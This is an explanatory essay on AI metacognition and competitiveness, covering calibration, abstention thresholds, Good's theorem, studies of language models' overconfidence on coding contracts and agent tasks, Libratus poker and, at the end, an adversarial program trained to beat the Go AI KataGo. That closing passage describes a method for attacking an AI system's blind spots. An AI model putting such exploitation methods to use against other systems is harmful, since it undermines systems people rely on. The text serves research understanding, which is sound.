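# Does awareness of its own failure modes make an AI system less competitive?

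## What self-knowledge is, and why it might help or hurt

An AI system's failure modes are the kinds of errors it makes repeatedly. A language model, a program that produces text in response to text, may invent a citation whenever a user asks about an obscure court case. A game-playing program may misjudge one kind of position but handle every other kind very well. Some systems can predict, more or less accurately, where they tend to fail and how likely they are to succeed at the current task. Psychologists call this ability metacognition in humans. AI researchers have applied the word to language models since about 2023, though *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, finds no agreement on what it covers.

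Knowing its own failure modes could help or hurt an AI system. A system that can tell its good answers from its bad ones can hold back the bad ones or ask for help with them. It can also waste time checking itself, turn down work it would have done well enough, and lose customers to a rival that answers without checking. Liu and colleagues report that students run into trouble in both directions: weak students often overestimate themselves and prepare too little, while underconfident ones may spend their effort in the wrong places.

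Saying that an AI system "knows" a weakness means that its estimates of its own success match its actual results. This describes the system's outputs and implies nothing about inner experience.

### Awareness and caution

People who argue about the drawbacks of self-knowledge tend to confuse a system's general knowledge of its weaknesses, its estimate of how likely it is to succeed at the current task, and cautious behaviour.

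General self-knowledge is a fact about a model that isn't tied to a particular question, such as that it is unreliable on citations. Self-assessment is an estimate of whether a specific answer, plan or action will succeed. The psychologist John Flavell made a similar distinction for people in 1979. As *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes his model, it separates what people know about their abilities from what they feel about their current state of mind. A system can have general self-knowledge without self-assessment. For example, it might correctly report that a fifth of its citations are false but be unable to tell which ones.

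A model can be cautious without self-knowledge. If it refuses every medical question, or ends every reply with a warning, it is following a rule that would work the same way if it were always right. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) describes this with a scheme that the psychologists Nelson and Narens proposed in 1990, in which one level of a mind does the task and a higher level watches it (monitoring) and steers it (control). Control without monitoring is a blanket policy, which treats right and wrong outputs alike. A system can also have monitoring without control, in which case it has a good estimate of whether it is right but doesn't act on it.

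When a careful system loses to a bold one, the loss is evidence against self-knowledge only if the careful system mainly refused tasks it would have failed. If it refused tasks indiscriminately, the loss only shows that timidity was a disadvantage.

### Calibration and discrimination

Self-assessments can be good or bad in two separate ways. To see how, suppose a system faces 100 tasks. It has a 90% chance of success on each of its 60 strong tasks and a 20% chance on each of its 40 weak ones. If it attempts everything, on average it will succeed at 54 strong tasks and 8 weak ones, 62 in all.

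If the system attaches a confidence of 62% to every task and succeeds on 62% of them, it is perfectly calibrated. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success. For example, when a calibrated system gives answers at 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Yet the 62% figure is useless for choosing between tasks, because the system has no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks it will succeed at than to tasks it will fail.

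If the system instead reports 99% on the strong tasks and 95% on the weak ones, it predicts about 97 successes but gets 62. It is very poorly calibrated, and overconfident because it predicts more successes than it gets. But it still ranks every strong task above every weak one.

Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The system that always reports 62% scores 0.5. The overconfident system scores about 0.86, counting ties as half. A system that reported the true figures of 90% and 20% would score the same, because AUROC depends only on the ranking. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large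 Language Models* (2025) uses it for that reason, alongside a separate measure of calibration.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compute it by sorting answers into ten equal groups by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. With only two levels of confidence, there are only two gaps to average. The overconfident system is off by 9 points on its strong tasks and 75 on its weak ones, for an ECE of about 0.35. The flat system's ECE is zero.

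Bad calibration is much the easier of the two defects to repair. Anyone who has the overconfident system's track record can relabel its 99% as 90% and its 95% as 20% without losing any information. Relabelling can't fix the flat 62%, because a system that gives every task the same number provides no information about which tasks it is more likely to get right. Xie and colleagues describe several current language models as having the repairable defect, with confidence that ranks answers well but is badly scaled.

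### When an attempt is worth making

Confidence affects results only through what the system does with it, and the simplest thing it can do is abstain: decline to answer or act, for example by replying "I don't know". Let a success pay 1 point, a failure cost λ points (the Greek letter lambda, standing for the price of an error), and an abstention pay 0. An attempt with success chance p is then worth p − (1 − p)λ on average, and this is above zero exactly when

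p > λ/(1 + λ).

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule but starts from a confidence threshold, t, and derives the penalty from it. Exams for language models would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. A threshold of 50% corresponds to λ = 1, and a threshold of 90% to λ = 9. Setting t to zero gives the ordinary exam, in which a wrong answer scores the same as a blank.

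Applied to the 100 tasks, the rule gives these average results:

| Policy | Successes | Failures | Points if λ = 1 | Points if λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt all 100 | 62 | 38 | 24 | 62 |
| Attempt only the 60 strong tasks | 54 | 6 | 48 | 54 |
| Decline 40 tasks at random | 37.2 | 22.8 | 14.4 | 37.2 |

At λ = 1, the threshold for attempting a task is a 50% chance of success, so an aware system attempts the strong tasks and declines the 40 weak ones. It scores twice as much as a system that attempts everything. A system that declines 40 tasks at random scores well below both, even though it refuses as often as the aware system.

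At λ = 0 the threshold is zero, so the aware system attempts every task and ties with the unaware one at 62. Its self-knowledge neither helps nor hurts. A system that kept declining its weak tasks would score 54, eight points lower, because it misjudged the penalty for errors, even though its estimates of its own chances were correct.

General knowledge of one's weaknesses has some value in this setting too, though less. If λ is raised to 2, the threshold becomes two thirds. A system with no self-knowledge attempts everything and scores −14. A system that knows only its overall success rate of 62%, which is below the threshold, declines everything and scores 0. A system that can tell strong tasks from weak ones scores 42.

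Telling tasks apart also helps only when the penalty for an error, λ, is between 0.25 and 9, because below that range even the weak tasks are worth attempting and above it not even the strong ones are. The advantage over the best policy that treats all tasks alike peaks at about 44 points near λ = 1.6, where a system that can't tell tasks apart would score the same by attempting all of them or none.

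Abstaining can score above or below zero. If a declined task goes to a stronger model or a person, and this earns v points, the threshold rises to (λ + v)/(1 + λ). If a refusal annoys a paying customer, v is negative and the system should attempt more tasks.

### What it means to be competitive

Whether self-knowledge makes a system less competitive can only be answered for a stated measure, such as score, speed, cost, profit, games won or users' choice. Changing the measure can reverse the ranking of two systems even when the systems stay the same. For example, a policy of attempting everything produces more successes than a policy of attempting only strong tasks (62 to 54), but a smaller share of its attempts succeed (62% to 90%) and it earns fewer points at λ = 1 (24 to 48).

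Self-checking takes time, but skipping weak tasks saves time. If similar tasks keep arriving and every attempt takes equally long, a system that skips its weak tasks succeeds at more tasks per hour than the bold system, even when errors carry no penalty (λ = 0), as long as the check takes less than about 27% as long as an attempt. The tie at 62 depends on there being exactly 100 tasks and enough time for all of them.

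The check also deducts k points per task. At λ = 1, the aware system scores 48 − 100k and the unaware system scores 24, so the check improves the score if k is below 0.24, just under a quarter of the value of one success. When the penalty for errors is smaller, the deduction must be smaller too for the check to be worthwhile. At λ = 0.5, the two systems score 51 and 43 before the deduction, so k must be below 0.08.

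### Good's theorem

There is a general argument that the check cannot hurt if it uses no resources. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why we should prefer to act on a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is also correct relative to its evidence. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the argument in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related one in 1931, and L. J. Savage had proved the result in 1954.

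Good showed that a rational decision-maker who can make a free observation before choosing never lowers its expected payoff by making it. The 100 tasks at λ = 1 show why. Without the check, the system cannot tell the tasks apart and must choose one act for all of them. Attempting yields 48 points from the strong tasks and −24 from the weak ones, 24 in total, and declining yields 0, so the best it can do is 24. With the check, it chooses separately for each group: 48 from attempting the strong tasks, 0 from declining the weak ones. In general, picking the best act for each possible result and adding up cannot give less than adding up first and picking one act for everything, because using the same act everywhere is still among the options. In symbols, for any payoffs f(j, k) from act j under result k,

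Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the result. This happens at λ = 0, where the system attempts the task whether the check comes out well or badly.

The theorem concerns expected payoff and doesn't guarantee the outcome of any single case. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, give the example of a horse-racing tip, which may mislead even though listening to it was the better plan.

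Good had in mind experiments on the outside world, but his result mostly carries over to self-assessment. He treated consulting one's own stored evidence as one more observation, worth making if it takes almost no time or effort. Self-assessments are also rarely certain, but Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to uncertain evidence. The philosopher Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, extended it to cases where the decision-maker thinks further without making a new observation. His version requires the decision-maker to expect its future self to be calibrated. Supposing that it will end up with confidence r in a claim, it must now give that claim probability r.

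Ahmed and Salow constructed a case where that trust is misplaced. A clock has a single hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. An observer who looks can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If it points to 53, the observer can exclude everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those three are even, so the observer now thinks "even" is 67% likely, pays 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the number is even, and loses. The same thing happens at every position, because odd numbers have even neighbours and even numbers have odd ones, so the observer always bets on the wrong parity. An observer who had never looked would have bought nothing. The case assumes, controversially, that one can receive evidence without being able to tell which evidence one has received, but it illustrates a more ordinary risk in self-assessment. If a system is most confident where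 it fails, so that it reports 20% on its strong tasks and 90% on its weak ones, then at λ = 1 it attempts the wrong 40 and scores −24.

### Where the guarantee gives way

The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the information is free. Ahmed and Salow specify that free information must cost no time or lost opportunity, as well as no money, and Wheeler holds that the supposed exceptions to the theorem all hide a cost of learning. Once that cost is counted, the problem becomes an ordinary trade-off, like keeping k below 0.24. If learning cost nothing, a system would never have a reason to stop. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) notes that buyers who can inspect goods for free will want to inspect more and more at each step. A system that checks its answer could likewise go on to verify that check.

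The system must also act well on what it learns. Skyrms's example of failure is a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst available act. A milder version is a system that has to follow a poor signal. Suppose the self-check labels tasks as strong or weak and is right 60% of the time. A system that always follows the label scores 19.2 at λ = 1, worse than the 24 it would get by attempting everything. Following the label becomes worthwhile once it is right more than two thirds of the time. If the system may overrule the label, it can still score 24. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a related result for decision-makers who work with a whole set of probabilities and judge each plan by its worst case. Free information can have negative value for them if they must act on the signal, but not if they may ignore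 it. The opposite failure deserves as much attention in language models. As the title of *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) suggests, a system may produce a sound estimate but gain nothing from it because the estimate never affects its behaviour.

The theorem defines payoff by the decision-maker's own scoring, but whoever ranks the competitors may score differently. A system that subtracts 1 point for each error will decline its weak tasks. If the ranking ignores errors, the system finishes with 54 points against 62, even though it chose correctly under its own scoring. This outcome isn't inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a single model may be the best at every threshold, as long as the instructions state the threshold. A system that knows its own chances of success and the penalty for an error can adjust, but if it has to guess the penalty,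 it may guess wrong.

Good's argument also assumes that the decision-maker is alone and that looking changes its beliefs but not the facts. Looking can change the facts, as in a comedy routine Skyrms recalls, where a man checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Other people's reactions can change the facts too. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) states the requirement as independence between acts and states of the world, and notes that the guarantee breaks down in games, where a player's act can alter the odds it faces. Other people can't react to a system's private estimate, but they can see its refusals. If customers who see it decline the 40 weak tasks take half of the 60 strong ones elsewhere, its score at λ = 1 drops from 48 to 24, the same as the system that never checked.

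## Language models offered paid contracts they may fail

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of contracts to write short Python programs. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code passed every test and lost $1 otherwise. A model that declined earned and lost nothing. This setup is close to the simplest case above, in which a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 and nobody reacts to a refusal.

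To control the odds, Barkan and colleagues took problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection of 1,140 Python tasks, and kept only the 271 that every model in the test could solve and the 193 that none could. Each game had nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable, which allows 512 (2⁹) patterns. Every model played one game for each pattern, so across the 512 games exactly half of the contracts at each point in the sequence were solvable. Dropping the tasks that only some models could solve probably made good and bad contracts easier to tell apart than they would be in ordinary business.

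A model that accepts every contract wins $1 half the time and loses $1 half the time, so on average it makes nothing, the same as a model that declines every contract. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the solvable half, for an average of 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 over the nine.

For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, without writing out any reasoning first. It could still see its earlier contracts, its own code, the results and its running profit. Barkan and colleagues warned in the instructions that some contracts were very hard, and that accepting a contract and failing it was a sign of overconfidence. They gave no results for declined contracts, so a model could learn that it had accepted too many contracts but not that it had declined too many.

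GPT-4.1 didn't learn from its failures. It accepted contracts at almost the same rate from the first to the ninth, its stated chances of success hardly changed, and its profit stayed at about zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, as a model with perfect foresight would, and its profit rose. Profits also rose a great deal for the other Claude Sonnet models and for GPT-4.5. More capable models tended to learn more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models were still overconfident at the ninth contract, predicting success more than half the time on average.

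### How declining more work raised profits

The higher profits came mainly from accepting fewer contracts. Barkan and colleagues found little improvement in the models' judgement about which contracts were solvable. Between the first contract and the ninth, this discrimination (measured by AUROC) rose slightly for most models, didn't improve for Sonnet 3.5, and fell for several of the smaller models.

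This can look odd, because declining contracts at random earns nothing. Let a be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and b the share of unsolvable ones. Half of the contracts are of each kind, so the average profit per contract is

(a − b)/2.

Suppose a model is highly confident about 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and less confident about the rest. Its AUROC is 0.70 regardless of which contracts it accepts. If it accepts everything, a and b are both 1 and it earns nothing, because its threshold for accepting contracts is too low for its ranking of them to make a difference. If it accepts only the contracts it is highly confident about, it earns (0.7 − 0.3)/2, or 20 cents per contract. Raising the threshold helps only up to a point, since a model that declines everything also earns nothing.

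Sonnet 3.5's stated chances of success fell only a little as its failures accumulated, yet it declined far more contracts. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. A contractor that cares only about average profit should accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success, but all the models behaved as if their threshold were higher. If a model's threshold is 80%, say, and most of its estimates are just above that, a small drop in confidence puts many contracts below the threshold. The models' risk aversion partly made up for their overconfidence, because a system that overestimates its chances should use a higher threshold. The two errors would stop offsetting each other if the stakes changed or the estimates became accurate.

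In this experiment, a model lost money because it didn't know its own limits, and even a crude correction recovered some of the loss. Better self-prediction would also help a misused system avoid the attempts most likely to fail and expose it.

### Predictions before and during a task

Barkan and colleagues also ran a simpler test on all 1,140 BigCodeBench problems. They asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each problem in one attempt, and separately had it try. They switched off the hidden step-by-step reasoning that many recent models can do before replying, because a model could have used it to solve the problem first and then reported the result as a prediction.

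Every model overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the problems better than chance. Newer and larger models from Meta's Llama family and OpenAI's GPT family were no better at this than their predecessors. In Anthropic's Claude family, the more capable models were less overconfident, and their discrimination also seemed to be improving, but from a lower starting point. Most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

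Longer tasks give a model more information for judging whether it will succeed. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each requiring a model to fix a bug in a real software project by reading files, running commands and editing code. Barkan and colleagues allowed ten models up to 70 such actions per task and asked for a new estimate of their chance of success after each action. The models were told that they would be judged on the accuracy of their estimates, not on their repairs. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task.

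This didn't happen for most of the models. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved in the early steps and then fell below where it had started. They quickly became confident about the tasks they would go on to solve, but their confidence in the tasks they would fail gradually rose too, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. Most of the OpenAI models got somewhat better at telling the groups apart. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, and some did worse.

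Most of these models are now old. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 date from 2024, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 from the first half of 2025. Even the newest two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, came out in the autumn of 2025 and have since had several successors. Overconfidence was still there in the next generation, however. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which calls for larger repairs spread over several files, to three models that were near the front at the start of 2026. A second copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished repair. In a further version, the second copy had to look for bugs in the repair before giving its estimate. The average estimates were roughly as follows:

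| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

If these hundred tasks had been contracts that paid as much for success as they charged for failure, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates would have led it to accept practically all of them and lose about $56. Accepting every contract would have cost Claude Opus 4.5 $46 and GPT-5.2-Codex $30. A model that knew only its average success rate on such work would have declined them all and lost nothing.

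Seeing the finished repair didn't help the models tell good work from bad. All three did this slightly better before the work than after it (for Claude, an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.55), though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer, who would otherwise have thought about how hard the task was. In one of their examples, where the repair failed, the model had estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and named a technical detail it would probably get wrong. After seeing the tidy repair, the reviewing copy estimated 82%.

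Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell as the work progressed, whereas the Sonnet models' estimates rose. Its average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. The methods may explain the difference, since Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy read the record and look for signs of confusion. Neither change was much use as a warning of failure. Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly further on the tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed, so stopping work whenever confidence dropped would have discarded good repairs along with bad ones.

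Searching for bugs brought the estimates down, but it cost 52 cents per task, against 23 cents for an ordinary review. GPT-5.2-Codex gained very little from the extra spending, because its estimates fell about as much on good repairs as on bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration by rescaling the ordinary estimates to fit past results (an ECE of 0.01, against 0.30 for the bug search). Rescaling doesn't improve the ranking, though, and with an AUROC of 0.58 the rescaled estimates are not far from the flat 62% of the earlier example. For Claude and Gemini, the search lowered confidence more on the bad repairs, the kind of improvement worth paying for, but the sample was too small to be sure of it.

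By October 2026, the gap between predicted and actual success was smaller in at least one strong model. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models anyone can download, and two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model estimated its chances of completing command-line tasks, such as configuring a server or processing data, from the task descriptions alone. On the TBLite benchmark, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

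The models differed far more in skill than in their predictions, which makes GLM-5.2 look by far the most self-aware in these figures. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 solved about 73% of tasks, Tmax-9B 55% and Qwen3.5-9B 42%. Adding the gaps to these rates gives average predictions of about 86%, 77% and 80%. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks, and its gap is smaller mainly because it solves more of them. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

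Suvarna and colleagues also found that, for a system that can make several attempts at a task, judging which of them worked can raise its score even if wrong answers carry no penalty. When Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each TBLite task and then picked the one it judged most likely to be right, its success rate rose from 42% to 54%. GLM-5.2, choosing from the same attempts, reached 65%, and a perfect judge would have reached 85%.

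### Whether models act on their own confidence

Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models in the contract experiment made approximately rational decisions based on their estimates of their chances of success. On this view, the models lost money because those estimates were wrong.

They tested this in two steps. They first grouped the decisions by how much profit the model had made so far, and looked in each group for the confidence level that best separated acceptances from refusals. Nearly all the decisions fell on the correct side of that cut-off. They then worked out how much the model must value each level of profit for its cut-offs to make sense. If u(w) is the value of having a profit of w dollars, and p is the cut-off at that point, a model exactly at the cut-off should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

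p·[u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p)·[u(w) − u(w − 1)].

For example, a cut-off of 80% at a profit of zero means that losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. For every model, the calculated values rose with profit, as they should for a rational contractor.

The second step is weaker evidence than it looks. Whatever p is, the two brackets in the equation have the same sign, so any set of cut-offs between 0 and 100% will give values that rise with profit, even cut-offs that make little business sense. The evidence for rationality therefore rests on the first step, which also has problems. A model that accepts almost everything will fit some low cut-off whether or not its decisions depend on its confidence. And because each model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, on the same line, the two were unlikely to conflict often.

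A stricter test is to vary the penalty for a wrong answer and see whether the model's decisions change. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models this way on three sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics to problems at the limits of expert knowledge. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. By the threshold rule, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10 points, and at least 99% confident when it is 100.

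The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. The clearest case is GPT-5-nano on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark. Its stated confidence averaged about 68% and was fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09. At penalties of 10 and above, it should have declined nearly every question, but its decisions matched what its stated confidence implied only 0.5% of the time. Explicitly instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made no real difference.

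Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold rule without changing the models, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On GPQA at high penalties, this turned GPT-5-mini's heavy losses into a score just above zero. The rule depends on accurate confidence estimates. On the hardest questions, from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91% but its answers were nearly always wrong, so the rule let many errors through. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence was too low in school mathematics, so the rule discarded correct answers and slightly lowered its score.

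Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this one. They asked models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and recorded each model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions much better than the difficulty or wording of the questions did, though much of the variation remained unexplained. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

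That bar would suit a test that deducts a little over three points per error, but it would lower the score on a more lenient test. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per error, its score would fall from 27.4 points per hundred questions to 16.6. Abstaining would raise its score only if the penalty were more than about 1.5 points. However, Kumaran and colleagues didn't state any penalty. They urged caution and falsely warned that some of the questions might have no correct option.

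To test whether confidence causes abstention or only accompanies it, researchers used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B, a model whose weights Google has made public. Activation steering adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity as it runs. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

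The effect is large, but its meaning is less certain. Kumaran and colleagues derived the pattern by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions where the preference was slight. The pattern may therefore include a simple tendency to abstain, which would change the abstention rate regardless of confidence. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering. But Gemma chooses whichever option it gives the highest probability, so such a shift is almost the same thing as the decision. More persuasive evidence is that, across all four models they analysed, confidence measured before abstaining was an option predicted which models abstained and when.

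Differences in design can explain much of the conflict between these studies. A model may refuse the questions it is least sure of and still fail to require more confidence when the penalty for errors rises. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes at one dollar, so they could test whether refusals followed confidence but not whether models became more cautious as the stakes changed. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty and left each model to work out how much confidence it needed to answer. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o the required confidence, it abstained more as the requirement rose, although it followed the instruction loosely. When its confidence was 80% and the required level was only 46%, it still abstained half the time.

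The models also had different reasons to refuse. In the contract experiment, they decided whether to accept before doing any work, and they could see their earlier losses. Wang and colleagues gave no feedback and asked for a best answer with a confidence level, which encourages models to answer. Both question-answering studies tested closely related DeepSeek models, which abstained readily in one and hardly at all in the other, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, a preliminary write-up on the forum LessWrong, attributes differences in its results partly to how the format of a question interacts with each model's threshold for answering.

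Kumaran and colleagues also had trouble getting some models to abstain. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Gemma hardly responded to the first wording of the instruction about thresholds, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions. Their results are good evidence that confidence guides abstention in models that already tend to abstain. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that stating a penalty is often not enough to make a model abstain. In that case, deployers would do better to set the threshold outside the model, using estimates checked against its past results.

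## Poker and Go programs whose opponents look for weaknesses

In the contract experiment, a model's weak spots cost it money only when a contract happened to involve one, because nobody was trying to make the models fail. In a game, an opponent who finds a kind of position that a program handles badly can steer towards it every time, so an error that is rare in ordinary play can decide most results. This happened to KataGo, a Go program that has been vulnerable to the same trick since 2022, although its developer knows about it. Libratus, an earlier poker program, did better because it repaired some of its weaknesses during the match.

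### How Libratus repaired its strategy overnight

Libratus plays heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the game. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds over the match. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. If the hands are treated as independent, luck would produce such a result about twice in 10,000 matches.

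The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for a program to work through even once. Libratus therefore had three modules. The first computed a strategy, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint, for a simplified version of the game. The simplified game allows only certain bet sizes and treats similar hands as identical, which reduces the 2.4 billion possible hands on the last betting round to 1.25 million groups. Libratus played this game against itself and kept a running total of regret for every action. Regret is what the action would have earned minus what the program's current mix of actions earned on average. Libratus then chose actions with high regret more often. Over many games the average regret approaches zero, and the strategy becomes hard to exploit.

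During play, the second module built and solved a more detailed version of the rest of the hand, including the exact bet the opponent had just made. It began doing this by the third betting round at the latest. If the solver assumes that the opponent follows the blueprint, the opponent can profit by doing something else. In one small test game, that assumption raised exploitability (how much more a strategy loses to its worst-case opponent than perfect play would) from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand. When the solver instead had to leave the opponent no better off than under the blueprint, whatever cards they held, exploitability fell to about 10.

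The third module, the self-improver, dealt with the first betting round. Early in a hand, Libratus mostly followed its blueprint, rounding an unfamiliar bet to the nearest size it had prepared for. Rounding $101 to $100 does little harm, but a bet of $150 may need a different reply from either $100 or $200. Each night, the self-improver looked at the first-round bet sizes that the four professionals had used most that day and measured how far each was from the nearest prepared size. It picked three, because the available computers could typically repair about three gaps in 24 hours, and computed a strategy for each. If a calculation had settled by morning, its result went into the blueprint.

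Earlier poker programs that learned during play usually tried to find and exploit the opponent's mistakes. Brown and Sandholm mostly avoided this, because a program that departs from balanced play to exploit one opponent becomes exploitable itself. Their program instead repaired its own strategy, and those repairs work against any opponent. The repairs didn't interrupt play, but they required a supercomputer.

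According to the main paper, Libratus chose which bet sizes to prepare for by how often the professionals used them and how far they were from sizes it had already prepared, not by how many chips it had lost to them. It might therefore have spent a night preparing for a bet size that the professionals used often but for no good reason. Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* describes the gaps as "holes" that the opponents had been able to identify and exploit, which makes it sound as if Libratus could tell which bets were beating it.

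Brown and Sandholm knew before the match that rounding would cause errors, and they wrote a procedure to look for them. The professionals showed which of these errors mattered by hunting for bets that seemed to work. Libratus only counted bets and measured distances. That was enough to detect the rounding errors, but the same procedure would have missed a flaw in how the program grouped its cards.

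### The self-improver's share in the win

Brown and Sandholm didn't measure the overnight repairs separately, so it is hard to say how much they contributed. They tested the other modules against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program and the best of its time. The blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, give or take 15. With the second module, it won by 63, give or take 28. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs by only 12 and 24, so Libratus was well ahead of the field without any overnight repairs. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown also calls the techniques behind the second module a key component of Libratus.

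However, Baby Tartanian8 wasn't looking for gaps in Libratus's strategy, so this test couldn't show how much the repairs helped against the professionals, who were. Another experiment by Brown and Sandholm gives some idea of how much an unrepaired gap can weaken a program. In a small version of poker with three bet sizes, they gave a program a strategy for only two. Its exploitability was 1.465 big blinds per hand when it rounded the missing bet to a familiar size, and 0.119 when it computed a new response instead. Libratus's own gaps were much narrower because its blueprint covered many bet sizes in the early rounds, and Brown and Sandholm call the remaining error small.

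In TribLive's *how a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*, Dong Kim says that whenever the professionals thought they had found a weakness, either they had been wrong about it or Libratus fixed it. If they were mostly wrong, Libratus was too strong from the start, but if they were mostly right, its fixes protected a lead that they might otherwise have reduced. Kim's account fits both explanations, and separating them would take a second match with the self-improver switched off.

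Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played games with more than two players (*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019).

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, which was released in 2019 and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the attack. For any position, KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the program's chance of winning, and this estimate is a form of self-assessment. KataGo then searches ahead through possible continuations, and the number of visits per move measures how much it searches.

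Wang and colleagues trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. It started from random play and faced frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, so it could predict KataGo's replies during its own search, but it couldn't see the network's weights. The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers began with early, weaker versions of KataGo. As the attacker improved, they moved to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

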